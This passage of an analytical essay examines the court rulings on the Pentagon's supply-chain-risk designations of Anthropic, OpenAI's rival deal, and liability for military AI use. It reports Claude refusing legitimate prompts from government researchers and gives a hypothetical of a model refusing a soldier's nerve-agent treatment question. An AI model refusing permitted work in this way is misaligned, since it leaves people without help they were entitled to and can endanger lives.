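Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

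The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered using a law meant for suppliers the country cannot do without. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose a different supplier, but objected to the government punishing Anthropic.

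On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The table compares the rulings. Its account of the D.C. Circuit's ruling comes from the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

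| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
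| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The Pentagon acted because of a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" mattered most. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The majority replied that people can manipulate something without meaning harm, and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling this a "certainty", not merely a risk. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according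 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a narrower statute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law. Steptoe reports that she read both statutes as requiring malicious intent. The summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is probably a mistake, because she would then have had little reason to dissent.

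The majority is right that a maker's good intentions don't protect soldiers if the software they depend on refuses a task during an operation. But every maker of a commercial language model trains it to refuse something. If that counts as manipulation, most of the models the Pentagon could buy meet this part of the definition, and whether a supplier is excluded depends largely on whether the defence secretary judges it necessary. Katsas suggested at the hearing that an "unpredictable" model was enough to cause concern, but Axios noted that this problem is not unique to Anthropic.

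Henderson's reading fits better with how an armed force can protect itself. When a maker announces a limit, the force can plan for it by testing the model, keeping another one ready or buying elsewhere, but it cannot plan for a hidden fault. An open refusal may still be a good reason not to buy a product, but it is a weaker reason to class the seller with saboteurs.

The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The America First Policy Institute urged the judges not to rehear the case. Morse (2026),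 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### The refusals in the record

The D.C. majority needed some reason to think that Claude might fail the military. According to Steptoe, one piece of evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California ruling describes in more detail. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

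The episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it does support a narrower worry, because the maker's training got in the way of legitimate work and the users found out only when they needed an answer. A unit under fire cannot wait for a fix as a laboratory usually can. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by testing Claude Gov on the requests its staff are likely to make. According to the California record, the Pentagon has already tested models on prompts that imitate real use.

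Steptoe also reports evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The California record shows only that an executive asked about an operation, probably the raid on Maduro, and contains no evidence of an attempt to stop it. Michael's own memorandum said that the existing terms clearly permitted the use. If both courts had the same incident in mind, the D.C. majority gave the executive's question much more weight than Lin did.

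Neither piece of evidence involves the two limits that caused the dispute, which were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The majority's argument about training does not show that Claude Gov would refuse to guide an autonomous weapon. It might comply, and then the ban on such use would depend entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, except that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI added that the agreement refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limit. Even on that reading, the clause mostly repeats restrictions the state had already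 placed on itself. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even to lawful uses.

OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of its own safety software. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the description may be unfair. If OpenAI's software can block a request, the company has more power over its model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not monitor or alter after delivery. The D.C. majority's reasoning seems to cover such software too, since the software is meant to stop a model from doing certain things.

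In public, OpenAI left decisions about operations to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military action and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. This is a reasonable position on who decides to go to war, but OpenAI is still responsible for judging whether its model is fit for the tasks that follow, because it knows things about the model that the government does not.

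### If the state removes the maker's limits

The two courts ruled on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of two statutes. They did not decide who is responsible for a wrongful death, and no victim's family was a party to either case. A government that insists on "any lawful use" takes a decision about the system's limits away from the maker, which raises the question of whether the blame also shifts to the government.

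Suppose a maker's trials show its model mistaking ambulances for troop carriers. The maker tells the defence ministry and asks for a ban on using the model in autonomous weapons. The ministry refuses, connects the model to an armed drone, and the drone destroys an ambulance. The ministry knew of the danger when it chose this use, so it bears most of the blame. The maker still has to explain why it supplied a model to a customer that had rejected the warning. It would have a much better answer if the government had compelled it to supply the model, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

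Now suppose that the maker knew about the ambulances and said nothing. The ministry still chose the use, but without the one fact that might have changed its mind. Removing a limit gives the state the power to choose, but it doesn't give the state the maker's knowledge. The maker is still to blame for its silence, even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

Removing a limit also matters only for deaths that the limit might have prevented. Anthropic's two bans were still in its terms when the missiles hit the school in Minab. Neither ban prohibited an officer from approving a target that software had proposed, and American officials say that humans made the final decisions. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use" a month earlier, that would not have changed anyone's share of the blame for Minab.

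The state's responsibility does grow in one respect. A government that refuses suppliers any say in operations cannot fairly blame them if it chooses the wrong operation. It can blame them only for the product and what they told it about the product. And if the Pentagon, having demanded "any lawful use", uses a model for a task its maker had advised against, it cannot say that it relied on the maker's judgement.

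### If the maker keeps them

The responsibility a maker takes on by insisting on limits depends on how much control those limits give it over the customer's use of its model. A contractual ban that the maker cannot monitor or enforce gives it little control over any particular strike, while requiring officers to phone for permission would give it a great deal. If Anthropic had approved an exception during an operation and civilians had died as a result, the company would have helped make the decision and would have had to explain what it knew and why it agreed.

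Limits trained into a model give its maker a different kind of control. Soldiers might ask a model how to treat exposure to a nerve agent, and the model might refuse because its maker trained it to avoid questions about chemical weapons. If a soldier dies for lack of an answer, the refusal may be a cause of the death. The maker could have foreseen that military medics would ask such questions, so it is at fault if it sold the model to an armed force without checking for this problem. The Pentagon was right to treat refusals as a possible danger to life, though the same reasoning applies to any maker whose model refuses.

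Writing down a limit also creates evidence that the maker foresaw a risk. Anthropic has called Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, so it would struggle to claim that it never imagined the model making a serious mistake in a closely related task, such as ranking targets for an officer who has a minute to review each one. A list of banned uses can also mislead customers, who may assume that the maker has tested every use not on the list. The maker can prevent this by stating which permitted uses it has tested.

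Under American civil law, someone who takes on a protective task that they had no duty to perform can be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if others relied on them. Applied to AI, this rule might tempt makers to set no limits, so that nobody could accuse them of setting the wrong ones. But a maker that removes a limit still knows why it set it. A maker that knew its model failed at a task and removed the ban on that task to avoid looking involved would have more to answer for after a death than one that kept the ban and saw the customer break it.
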